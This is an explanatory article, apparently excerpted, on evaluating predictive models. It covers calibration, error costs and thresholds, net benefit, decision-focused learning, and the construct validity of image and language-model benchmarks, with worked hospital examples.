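After training on correctness alone, the model's ECE equalled its error rate and its AUC was 0.50, the same results a model that is always certain would get. The new reward cut the ECE to 0.03 while barely reducing accuracy. Most of that improvement doesn't require telling correct answers from incorrect ones, since a constant confidence of 62% would have had an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.24. The further drop in Brier score to 0.21 reflects what the model learned about which of its answers were more likely to be correct. On unfamiliar datasets its ECE was still 0.21.

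The token probabilities of the correctness-only model had an even higher AUC, 0.72, but an ECE of 0.36. The model had usually settled on an answer in its reasoning before writing it, so nearly every answer got a high probability. Since those probabilities ranked the answers well, recalibration on held-out questions might have achieved much of what the new reward did.

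## How the costs of different errors enter training, thresholds and metrics

Doctors cannot decide whether to call a patient back from a calibrated risk of 8% alone. They also have to weigh the harm of a needless follow-up against the harm of a missed case. An engineer can build this weighting into the training loss, or train the model without it and use it to set the threshold afterwards. The hospital also needs it to choose a metric for comparing models.

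### From costs to a threshold

Let *C*<sub>FP</sub> be the cost of a false positive (a needless follow-up) and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a false negative (a missed case). If a patient's risk is *p*, calling the patient back costs (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FP</sub> on average, and doing nothing costs *pC*<sub>FN</sub>. The doctors should call the patient back when doing nothing costs more:

$$p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

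The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. With the doctors' ratio of 19 to 1, it is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. At a 5% risk, following up and not following up have the same expected cost, 0.95 of a needless follow-up. Sick patients need the follow-up too, so the 19 should measure how much worse it is to miss a case than to find it, after subtracting the cost of the follow-up.

Doctors often disagree about how to weigh one error against another. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The usually recommended threshold is 10%, but clinicians from different countries suggested reasonable values from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses a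 5% threshold accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated, compared with up to 1.5 at a 40% threshold.

The formula works only if the model's predictions are calibrated. Suppose a model predicts half the true risk for every patient, so that 10% of the patients with a prediction of 5% are sick. Doctors who use the 5% threshold will then act only when the true risk exceeds 10%. They will unintentionally treat a missed case as 9 times as bad as a needless follow-up, instead of the 19 times that a 5% threshold implies.

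Choosing a threshold on statistical grounds also implies a judgement about how bad each error is. A threshold of 50%, the usual software default, treats both errors as equally bad. Another common method maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity (the share of sick patients flagged) plus specificity (the share of healthy patients not flagged) minus 1. If the predicted probabilities are correct, the index is highest when the threshold equals the prevalence, the share of all patients who are sick. For the hospital that is 2%, which would make sense only if a missed case were 49 times as bad as a needless follow-up.

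The formula also assumes that the hospital can examine everyone above the threshold. If it has only 500 appointments and more than 500 patients have a risk above 5%, it should start with those at highest risk.

### Costs in the training loss

To put the costs into training, an engineer can multiply the loss for every sick patient by a weight *w*, here 19. Copying each sick patient's record 19 times would have much the same effect. With a weighted log loss, the best prediction for a patient with true risk *q* is no longer *q*:

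$$p_w(q) = \frac{wq}{wq + (1-q)}$$

A true risk of 2% becomes a prediction of 28%, 5% becomes 50%, and 20% becomes 83%. The default cut-off of 50% now picks out the patients with a true risk above 5%. If the model learned equally well either way, the doctors would call back the same patients.

The predictions are no longer probabilities of disease, so nobody should show them to patients as such. Someone who didn't know about the weights might apply the 5% threshold to these predictions and count the costs twice. The doctors would then call back everyone with a true risk above about 0.28%, as if a missed case were 361 times as bad as a needless follow-up. Dividing the predicted odds by 19 recovers the original risks.

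Engineers also use such weights simply because one class is rare. Balancing the hospital's 200 sick and 9,800 healthy patients takes a weight of 49 on each sick patient, which moves the effective threshold to 2%. Van Calster and colleagues object that this confuses how rare a disease is, which depends on the population, with how bad it is to miss, which depends on the decision.

In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) tested whether real models follow the formula. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, giving the pneumonia cases 70%, 90% or 99% of the total weight. Its predictions shifted as the formula implies. The weights also changed what the network learned about the X-rays, which matters because the two approaches lead to the same decisions only if the network learns equally well under both.

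### Learning and choosing

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) challenge the belief that a model trained on the user's costs will perform better when judged by those costs. They separate a classifier's task into learning how likely each class is for a given image and choosing an answer based on those probabilities and the costs. Training rarely happens in these two steps, but one can analyse the result as if it did.

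Their formula for weighted predictions covers any number of classes. If *q<sub>k</sub>* is the probability of class *k*, and *u*(*y*, *k*) is the value of answering *y* when the truth is *k*, the best prediction under the weighted loss is

$$p_y^u(q) = \frac{\sum_k u(y,k)\,q_k}{\sum_j \sum_k u(j,k)\,q_k}$$

The prediction for each answer is therefore proportional to its expected value. If only correct answers have value, and a correct answer for class *y* is worth *w<sub>y</sub>*, the prediction for class *y* is *w<sub>y</sub>q<sub>y</sub>* divided by the sum of *w<sub>k</sub>q<sub>k</sub>* over all classes. An engineer can get these predictions by training with the weights, or by training without them and applying the formula afterwards.

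The two routes can give different results because the weights also change how much the loss falls when the model learns to distinguish cases. Suppose half the X-rays in a group show pneumonia, and the model could learn to split the group into two equal parts with rates of 10% and 90%. Under ordinary log loss, this would lower the average loss from 0.69 to 0.33. If pneumonia instead has 99 times the weight of its absence, and the two weights average 1, the best prediction is 99% for the whole group before the split, and 92% for the low-rate part and 99.9% for the high-rate part after it. The loss then falls only from 0.056 to 0.039, about a twentieth as much as before. Making both weights larger would not help, because engineers would normally compensate with smaller training steps.

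At very low probabilities the effect reverses, and the weighted loss rewards learning more than the ordinary loss does. Autor and colleagues accept that weighting could therefore help in some settings, possibly including the hospital's. With weights of 19 to 1, again averaging 1, an error in estimating a risk near 5% counts as much as under ordinary log loss. Near 50% it counts about a fifth as much, and near zero almost twice as much. This shifts the emphasis towards patients whose treatment is in doubt, so the hospital cannot choose its approach from theory alone.

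Autor and colleagues ran their main tests on a public collection of chest X-rays. They used the 91,324 images that had a single label, either one of fourteen diseases or "no finding". In each test they either gave one disease 99 times the weight of every other class or weighted all classes by their rarity. They also fine-tuned image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs, with the extra weight on the hardest class. They scaled the weights so that always predicting the base rates gave the same loss with and without weighting.

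Each model was trained five times with the weights and five times without. The table gives the average of the best results from each run. Both versions are scored on the weighted loss, where lower is better. Utility is the total weight of the correctly classified images divided by the number of images, so higher is better.

| Class given extra weight | Weighted loss, costs in training | Weighted loss, costs applied afterwards | Utility, costs in training | Utility, costs applied afterwards |
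|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All X-ray classes, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

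Applying the costs after training gave a lower average loss in all seven tests. In every test except infiltration, its worst run had a lower loss than the best run of weighted training. For pneumonia, the average loss was 7% lower and utility was nearly 6% higher. Leaving the costs out did worse than weighted training for pneumonia, so the model's users still needed to apply them at some stage.

The evidence for better decisions is weaker than the evidence for a lower loss. Utility did not improve for cardiomegaly or infiltration, and it rose by only 0.001 for cats. Pneumonia made up 0.3% of the training images. At that rate the test set, a fifth of the data, would contain only about 55 cases, so a few heavily weighted images could noticeably change the result. The researchers also picked each run's best point in training by its score on the test data, which inflates the scores of both methods.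 The working paper has not been peer reviewed.

The effect may be small in the hospital's problem, which has only two classes. Autor and colleagues describe the earlier pneumonia results by Caplin and colleagues as statistically significant but economically small, and suspect that the harm grows with the number of classes. They also cite a 2022 comparison by Vanderschueren and colleagues, who concluded that using the costs in the decision at all matters more than whether they enter during or after training. Keeping the costs out of training still makes them easier to change. If the doctors revise their ratio from 19 to 9, they can move the threshold to 10% the same day, while a weighted model would need retraining or a correction to its output.

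### Training on the decision itself

Researchers in logistics and planning often argue for the opposite approach, decision-focused learning, which trains a prediction model on the cost of the decisions made with it. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, explains its best-known loss, which Elmachtoub and Grigas introduced under the name "smart predict-then-optimize", or SPO:

$$\ell(\hat{c}, c) = c^{\top} w^*(\hat{c}) - c^{\top} w^*(c)$$

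Here *c* is the list of actual costs, *ĉ* is the prediction of *c*, and *w*\*(·) is the lowest-cost decision for a given list of costs. The loss is the actual cost of the decision chosen using *ĉ* minus the actual cost of the best decision.

Suppose a driver can choose between a motorway that always takes 60 minutes and a mountain road whose time varies. If the model predicts 90 minutes for the mountain road but it would have taken 65, the prediction is off by 25 minutes, but the driver correctly takes the motorway, so the SPO loss is zero. If the model predicts 59 minutes and the mountain road takes 64, the prediction is off by only 5 minutes, but the driver takes the slower road, so the SPO loss is 4 minutes.

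Liu gives a similar example in which the cost of one route depends on a condition *x*, such as the weather. A straight line fitted by least squares follows the data well overall but puts the switching point between routes at *x* = 4, when it should be near 1. A line with a much worse fit puts it in the right place. The relationship is curved, so no straight line can be accurate everywhere. Least squares fits the line partly to values of *x* where the choice of route is obvious, which makes it less accurate near the correct switching point.

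Like accuracy, the SPO loss is hard to train on because a small change in a prediction usually leaves the decision, and so the loss, unchanged. When the decision does change, the loss jumps. Researchers therefore replace it with smoother approximations, and many methods also have to solve the planning problem repeatedly during training.

Whether decision-focused training is worth the effort depends mainly on whether the model can represent the true relationship. If it can, and there is enough data, ordinary training does better. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) proved this for a broad class of problems in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*. With large samples, ordinary training is never more likely than decision-focused training to exceed any given level of regret, which measures how much worse a decision is than the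 best possible one. Every observation, even one far from the switching point, helps to estimate a correctly chosen model, and a loss based only on decisions discards much of this information.

If the model has the wrong form, decision-focused training does better than ordinary training. More data will bring ordinary training closer to the best overall fit, but that fit may still lead to bad decisions. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) shows that decision-focused training improves the two largest terms in the regret when the model is wrong, while ordinary training can still do better when the model is nearly right. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) points out that practically every model is wrong to some degree, so the choice between the two methods depends on how wrong the model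 is.

*Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) compares two methods on simulated transport problems. Both used linear models and made cautious decisions to allow for prediction errors, but only one was trained with the decision rule it would later use. That method's decisions were as good or better in every comparison, even though its predictions were less accurate. The two did about equally well on smaller problems with linear data, and the gap was clearer on larger problems with nonlinear data.

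These results fit those of Autor and colleagues fairly well, because large neural networks can represent complicated relationships and so can improve accuracy in one place with less loss elsewhere. The kind of decision probably matters too. In the earlier blood marker example, the model trained on the Brier score wrongly left out the larger group. Recalibration would fix this without retraining, because the hospital makes a single yes-or-no decision and the model ranked the two groups correctly. Recalibration could not help if the model had ranked the patients wrongly. A planner choosing among thousands of routes also has no single threshold to correct.

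With a flexible model and plenty of data, the hospital should train on ordinary log loss and apply the costs through the threshold. If the doctors wanted a five-question scorecard they could add up by hand, putting the costs into training would be worth trying. In either case, the hospital can compare the two approaches by the total cost of their errors on held-out patients.

### What the AUC leaves out

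The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX prediction by 100 would leave the model's AUC unchanged, but surgeons who followed the model would then never recommend advanced surgery, even to women at extremely high risk. For the same reason, the cardiovascular model NICE Framingham could overestimate risks and still have a higher AUC than QRISK2.

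Van Calster and colleagues reject the further criticism that the AUC is misleading for rare diseases. They argue that it was never meant to reflect costs and has the same clear interpretation whether a disease is rare or common. But they agree that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful. The data scientist who required an AUC of 0.7 before a project could go ahead was using a threshold unrelated to what users would do with the predictions.

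### Net benefit

Net benefit puts the costs into the metric. If a model is tested on *n* patients at threshold *t*, and TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, then

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The factor *t*/(1 − *t*) is the cost ratio from the threshold formula. At a threshold of 5% it is 1/19, so 19 needless follow-ups cancel out the benefit of finding one case. Calling back nobody has a net benefit of zero, and a perfect model's net benefit equals the prevalence, which is 0.02 for the hospital.

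Suppose the hospital tests two models on its 10,000 patients. Model A ranks patients better, as its higher AUC shows, but it understates their risks and puts only 300 above the 5% threshold. Model B is better calibrated. The hospital also tests model A after recalibration. The table includes accuracy and the F1 score, a popular metric that combines the share of flagged patients who are sick with the share of sick patients who are flagged.

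| | Patients called back | Sick patients found | Accuracy | F1 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 300 | 90 | 96.8% | 0.36 | 0.0079 |
| Model B | 1,500 | 160 | 86.2% | 0.19 | 0.0089 |
| Model A, recalibrated | 1,500 | 170 | 86.4% | 0.20 | 0.0100 |
| Call back nobody | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Call back everyone | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% | 0.04 | −0.0316 |

For model A, the calculation is 90/10,000 − (210/10,000)/19 = 0.0079. Recalibration raises this to 0.0100. Across the 10,000 patients, the difference is equivalent to finding 21 more cases with no extra needless follow-ups, or to avoiding 400 needless follow-ups while finding the same number of cases.

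A hospital that chose by AUC would pick model A over model B. If it then used A without recalibrating it, 70 more sick patients would go undetected than with B. Accuracy and F1 would also favour A without recalibration over both B and the recalibrated A, although calling back nobody would give the highest accuracy.

Users who disagree about how to weigh the errors can calculate net benefit at several thresholds and plot the results as a decision curve, next to the curves for calling back everyone and calling back nobody. The next table gives four points on such a curve for the earlier screening model that predicts only 0.25%, 2% or 30%. The observed rates for those predictions were 0.5%, 4% and 20%.

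| Threshold | Patients called back | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of calling back everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 0.0141 | 0.0101 |
| 5% | 500 | 0.0079 | −0.0316 |
| 10% | 500 | 0.0056 | −0.0889 |
| 25% | 500 | −0.0033 | −0.3067 |

At a threshold of 25%, using the model is worse than having no model. Doctors with this threshold would call back 500 patients whose predicted risk is 30%, but only 20% of them are sick, too few to justify the follow-ups. A reliability curve would reveal this overestimate, and the decision curve shows which users it would harm.

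### Guidance on which measures to report

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster et al., The Lancet Digital Health, December 2025) reviews 32 measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. It is guidance from STRATOS, an international initiative on statistical methods for observational studies. It assesses whether each measure is proper, in the same sense as a loss function, and whether it either reflects only statistical performance or properly accounts for the costs of errors. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, fourteen meet one, and only F1 meets neither.

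The guidance recommends reporting four things:

- the AUC;
- a calibration plot;
- net benefit with a decision curve, or a similar measure of clinical usefulness;
- a plot of the predicted risks, shown separately for people with and without the condition.

Accuracy, F1 and other measures based on a yes-or-no classification are improper at most thresholds doctors would use. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the ADNEX model had an AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Recalibration improved all the strictly proper measures and left the AUC unchanged, but it made most of the summary measures based on classification, including accuracy and F1, markedly worse. It raised the predicted risks, which put more women above the 10% threshold. The model therefore found more of the malignant tumours but also gave more false alarms, and these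 measures don't weight missed tumours and false alarms by the harm each causes.

The same test shows that a model with a high AUC can add little net benefit over operating on everyone. Before recalibration, the model flagged 414 women with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones at the 10% threshold, for a net benefit of 0.44. Giving all 894 women advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.43, because almost half had cancer and a 10% threshold counts a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation.

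### Objections to net benefit

Van Calster and colleagues argue that the formula counts true negatives and false negatives indirectly, in response to the complaint that it ignores them. The number of sick patients is fixed, so each additional case found is one fewer missed. Likewise, the harm of a false positive is how much worse an unnecessary follow-up is than correctly leaving a healthy patient alone.

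Ferrer objects to the scale of net benefit. She shows that it equals the prevalence minus an expected cost, so a reader can't tell whether a value such as 0.0079 is good. She prefers to divide the expected cost of a model's errors by the cost of the best policy that ignores the model. A value above 1 then means that using the model is worse than ignoring it. For the hospital, the best policy without the model is to call back nobody, so model A scores 0.61, model B 0.55 and the recalibrated model A 0.50.

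Defenders of net benefit can point out that a decision curve already shows the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating nobody. Some people divide net benefit by the prevalence so that its maximum is 1, but decision scientists argue that this hides how many patients stand to gain. The dispute is about presentation, since both measures rank models identically at a given threshold on the same patients.

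A more important difference arises when analysts also use expected cost to choose the cut-off. With a missed cancer counted as nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation, the cut-off with the lowest expected cost for ADNEX was 6%, compared with the 10% implied by that ratio. The lower cut-off partly made up for the model's understated risks. Choosing the cut-off this way is sensible for finding out what a model could achieve after correction. Net benefit at 10% measures what would happen if surgeons took the predictions at face value, as they will unless someone tells them that the risks are understated.

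Net benefit at a single threshold also depends only on whether each prediction falls above or below it. The hospital's model could predict 30% or 90% for its highest-risk group and have the same net benefit at the 5% threshold, even though those patients would receive very different risk estimates. This is why the guidance also calls for a calibration plot.

Some uncertainty remains even with all four items. The guidance recommends confidence intervals where possible, except for measures of clinical usefulness, because statisticians still disagree about whether those measures should have them. Calculating net benefit from records also means assuming that doctors will follow the threshold and that finding a case early does as much good as the 19-to-1 ratio implies. The hospital could only check these assumptions by observing what happens to patients once the model is in use.

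## Whether a benchmark measures the concept it names

Reasoning in a language model is a construct, like intelligence or anxiety in people, so researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from behaviour. A benchmark for reasoning is therefore a proxy, much as health costs were a proxy for illness. The hospital can check its model against follow-up examinations, but researchers have no better record of reasoning to check the benchmark against.

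### Validity in psychological testing

Psychologists faced this problem first. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. Its chief innovation was the term construct validity. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) later explained the idea, which a subcommittee that included Meehl had first formulated.

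Cronbach and Meehl describe four types of validity. Predictive and concurrent validity both need a criterion, an independent measure of what the tester cares about. An employer might compare applicants' test scores with their work a year later (predictive), or compare current employees' scores with their present work (concurrent). Content validity depends on whether the questions cover the subject, as they should in a driving theory test. Construct validity matters when no single criterion or list of topics defines the quality the tester wants to measure.

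Cronbach and Meehl proposed testing many predictions at once. They called the web of predictions a nomological network, which Trochim, in *The Nomological Network*, translates as a "lawful network". A theory of anxiety, for example, might imply that scores rise before an exam, fall after successful therapy and have little to do with vocabulary. If these predictions hold, it is reasonable to interpret the scores as measuring anxiety. If one fails, the test or the theory may be wrong. Few psychologists do this much testing. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown, so AI researchers are borrowing a standard that psychology often fails to meet.

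Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, objected to dividing validity into separate types that can substitute for one another, because a test publisher could then collect only the easiest kind of evidence. Messick wanted a unified concept that also took account of what happens when people act on the scores.

Scholars still disagree about whether validity belongs to a test or to the way people interpret its scores, and Freiesleben and Zezulka describe both positions. Borsboom and colleagues (2004) hold that a test is valid if the attribute it measures causes the differences in scores, as temperature moves the mercury in a thermometer. Kane (2013) holds that only an interpretation or use of its scores can be valid. On his view, an MNIST score can be good evidence that a model recognises digits like those in the test set but poor evidence that it can read a doctor's handwriting.

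Freiesleben and Zezulka think the two positions are compatible, because one concerns what validity is and the other how to establish it. They follow Kane, whose approach suits benchmarks because different people draw very different conclusions from the same score. But the other position is a useful warning that a careful argument about what a "reasoning" score means could still be wrong if language models have no single ability that corresponds to the word.

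### Five inferences from a score

In Kane's method, the researcher states the intended conclusion, lists the conditions that would make it follow from the scores, collects evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the method to benchmarks by breaking broad conclusions into five smaller inferences.

| Inference | What someone concludes | Conditions |
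|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would score about the same on new cases from the same source | The test data are independent of the model, i.i.d. and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would score about the same on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and data; scores on one metric are informative about scores on others |
| Conceptualisation | The score holds for the task as people understand it, such as image classification | The learning problem captures the essentials of the task; the data represent its classes; the metric reflects success at it |
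| Predictability | The best score so far is about the best that anyone could achieve | The models are diverse and the dataset large enough; the data include the relevant features |
| Decision | Someone should act on the score according to a given rule | The rule reflects the costs and benefits; it is fair across subgroups; it has no harmful wider effects |

These conditions are sufficient, but a more modest conclusion needs fewer of them. Kane compares the steps to the spans of a bridge, where one failure can cut off the far side. Looking for the weakest step is therefore more useful than adding evidence to a strong one. If a vendor showed the hospital an excellent score on a million records, the generalisation step would be very secure, but the decision could still fail because clinic B records only half its cases.

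### ImageNet and progress in image classification

ImageNet is a thorough test of these inferences. In its best-known challenge, models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points, which started the rapid spread of deep learning. The best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Researchers took these numbers as evidence that computers were getting better at image classification in general.

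ImageNet's test set, with about 100 images per class, is large enough for results on it to generalise, but researchers had reused it for years and might have adapted their models to it. Recht and colleagues (2019) checked this by collecting a new test set with the original procedure. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. The drop was smaller for newer and more accurate models. Adaptation should have built up over time and made the drop larger for newer models, so Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to small differences in how the two sets of images were collected.

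Kornblith and colleagues (2019) also tested 16 ImageNet-trained models on other image collections and found that the models ranked in almost exactly the same order. Salaudeen and Hardt built a different dataset, ImageNot, and retrained six well-known learning algorithms on it from scratch. Each improvement that had helped on ImageNet brought a similar gain on ImageNot. This is stronger evidence of progress in the methods themselves, because none of these models had learned from ImageNet's pictures. However, absolute scores dropped a great deal on new datasets, and even small corruptions of an image could sharply reduce accuracy.

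ImageNet accuracy is an imperfect measure of object recognition because the dataset gives each photograph one label, even when several are plausible. Shankar and colleagues (2020) estimated that this is true of about 20% of its images. Suppose each of these images has two equally good labels, and a classifier that recognises every object has an even chance of choosing the recorded one. It would be marked right on the other 80% of images and on half of the ambiguous 20%, for a score of 90%. A model that scored 93% would also have to be predicting which labels the annotators chose.

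To deal with this, the challenge let a model make five guesses and counted them as correct if the recorded label was among them. Freiesleben and Zezulka show how this top-5 metric can mislead. For a picture labelled as a miniature schnauzer, a model scores full marks if it names that breed along with a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan. A model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign scores zero, even if the picture shows a dog sitting in a street.

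Researchers also disagree about how well ImageNet's classes represent the visual world. One of its creators described it as an attempt to map "the entire world of objects". Raji and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can represent general visual ability, and that builders of such benchmarks tend to choose tasks for convenience rather than derive them from a theory of that ability. Freiesleben and Zezulka view the classes more favourably, since the organisers drew them mostly at random from a larger set organised by WordNet, an established dictionary database, and tried to vary the size, pose and lighting of the objects. But the organisers later added 90 dog breeds, 9% of the classes, to make the task harder. Telling breeds apart may be a good test of fine visual detail, but few users need to do it for such a large share of their pictures.

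ImageNet supports conclusions about rankings much better than conclusions about absolute error rates. A model or method that did better on ImageNet usually did better on other collections of photographs too, so the field did make progress. But a 3.57% error rate on ImageNet does not imply that a model would be wrong on 3.57% of a newspaper's photographs. Even for rankings, a small lead may not mean much, because the gaps between models shrank when Beyer and colleagues (2020) rescored them with expert labels that allowed several answers per image.

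### What a low score cannot prove

A very poor result invites the opposite mistake, the conclusion that the thing itself is unpredictable. Sociologists considered this after the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. It used a 15-year survey of more than 4,200 families in large US cities, which deliberately concentrated on births to unmarried parents. Contestants had to predict outcomes at age 15, including school grades, perseverance, and whether the household had suffered material hardship. They submitted 160 models, and the organisers scored them on data from a survey wave that was not yet public. The score was

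$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y}_{\text{train}})^2}$$

where *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is the prediction for child *i* and *ȳ*<sub>train</sub> is the average outcome in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best model reached 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and only 0.03 for whether a parent had been laid off.

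The estimated scores are sound because the contestants could not have seen the answers, but the rankings are much less reliable. When the organisers repeatedly resampled the evaluation data, the winning model for grades changed more than half the time, because all the models performed about equally badly. This is the reverse of ImageNet, where the order of the models held up but the level of their scores did not.

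The scores don't show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The survey recorded 12,942 features, about three for every family, so the models had few examples for learning which features mattered. Important facts may also have been missing. If half the variation in grades came from family circumstances that the survey covered and half from relatives' help that it didn't cover, the best possible model would score 0.5 no matter how many families took part. Adding questions about that help could raise the score to 1.

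Lundberg and colleagues (2024) found examples of missing information by interviewing 40 children and their families, concentrating on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. One girl did better than expected because of strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey had not recorded. In other cases the survey had measured something too coarsely, or an important event happened after the survey. Better measurement could fix the first two problems, but it could not capture later events in advance.

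Some other outcomes are easier to predict. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study of people in their forties in which predictions of hourly wages scored 0.53 on the same scale, though employment status remained hard to predict. They conclude that predictions will probably stay poor with the data usually available, especially for young people in disadvantaged families. The challenge also showed that simple models with a few variables often do about as well as complicated ones.

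A model with a low *R*<sup>2</sup> can still be useful. The hospital's three-group model would score only about 0.07 on this scale, because its Brier score is barely better than that of a constant prediction, yet the hospital can use it to find half of all cases by calling back 5% of patients. Whether a score is good enough depends on the decision, so Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the inference from score to usefulness separately.

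### Language-model benchmarks and their definitions

The tasks in ImageNet and the Fragile Families Challenge were fairly concrete. Many language-model benchmarks are presented as measuring something more abstract, such as reasoning, safety or an understanding of other minds. For these benchmarks, Freiesleben and Zezulka add two requirements from Kane. Researchers need a theory of the construct that explains how it relates to other constructs, and test questions that sample the behaviour the theory describes.

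A test can fail to measure a construct by leaving part of it out or by letting something irrelevant affect the score. Suppose the hospital wants an assistant with good clinical reasoning and looks at scores on a multiple-choice medical exam. The exam doesn't test whether a model can decide which questions to ask a patient. A model may also lose points for ignoring the required answer format, or gain them because the exam questions were in its training data.

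*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks to see how benchmark designers handle these problems. The articles came from a keyword search of 46,114 papers from leading conferences up to 2024. A language model screened the matches, and 29 experts checked and coded those that remained. The table gives some of the main findings.

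| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the phenomenon it measures | 78.2% |
| Treats the phenomenon as a composite of several abilities | 61.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Uses only artificially constructed tasks | 28.5% |
| Reuses data from existing benchmarks, at least in part | 42.6% |
| Chooses at least some tasks because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
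| Scores answers by exact match, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Presents any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

When designers defined the concept their benchmark was meant to measure, the definition was contested 47.8% of the time. Two benchmarks for "harmlessness" might therefore disagree because their designers define it differently. Using convenient data can also cause problems. For example, the AIME, a mathematics competition often used as a benchmark, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model could do well on it and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

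These percentages describe what authors reported, and a benchmark can work well even if nobody has published evidence that it does. The coding also required considerable judgement. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The rare use of statistical tests is perhaps the hardest shortcoming to excuse, since designers can calculate a margin of error without defining reasoning.

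### Do benchmarks for the same concept agree?

Psychologists can test some of these claims with scores alone. People who do well on one test of a construct should usually do well on another test of it (convergent validity), and scores on tests of different constructs should be less closely related (discriminant validity). In 1959, Campbell and Fiske proposed checking both by measuring several traits with several methods. If scores from two questionnaires about different traits correlate more strongly than scores from a questionnaire and an interview about the same trait, the scores depend heavily on the method.

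Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks under eleven concepts, four for capabilities and seven for safety. They excluded eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because the answer format had distorted the results, which left 48.

Their main measure was Spearman's rank correlation. If *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between model *i*'s ranks on two benchmarks, and *n* models have no tied scores, it is

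$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one benchmark and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and exactly reversed rankings give −1.

Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks often did not. For refusal of harmful requests, detection of unsafe content, and bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative, so a developer could improve a model's standing on one bias benchmark and lower it on another. Because a word like "bias" may cover several largely unrelated things, Desai and colleagues don't take these results as proof that the benchmarks are badly made.

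The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. Only summarisation produced distinct rankings. The names of the benchmarks are therefore not enough evidence to report that a model is better at reasoning than at knowledge.

Desai and colleagues checked this on individual questions with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Its simplest form gives the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly as

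$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_j - b_i)$$

where *θ<sub>j</sub>* is the model's ability, *b<sub>i</sub>* is the question's difficulty, and σ is the function that turns log odds into a probability. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid a fifth of the answers. They then tried to predict them with one ability per model for both benchmarks, and again with a separate ability for each benchmark. The table shows how much the AUC improved with separate abilities. A value near zero means that a single ability was enough.

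| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Reasoning and reasoning | 0.016 |
| Knowledge and knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Refusal and refusal | 0.021 |
| Over-refusal and over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

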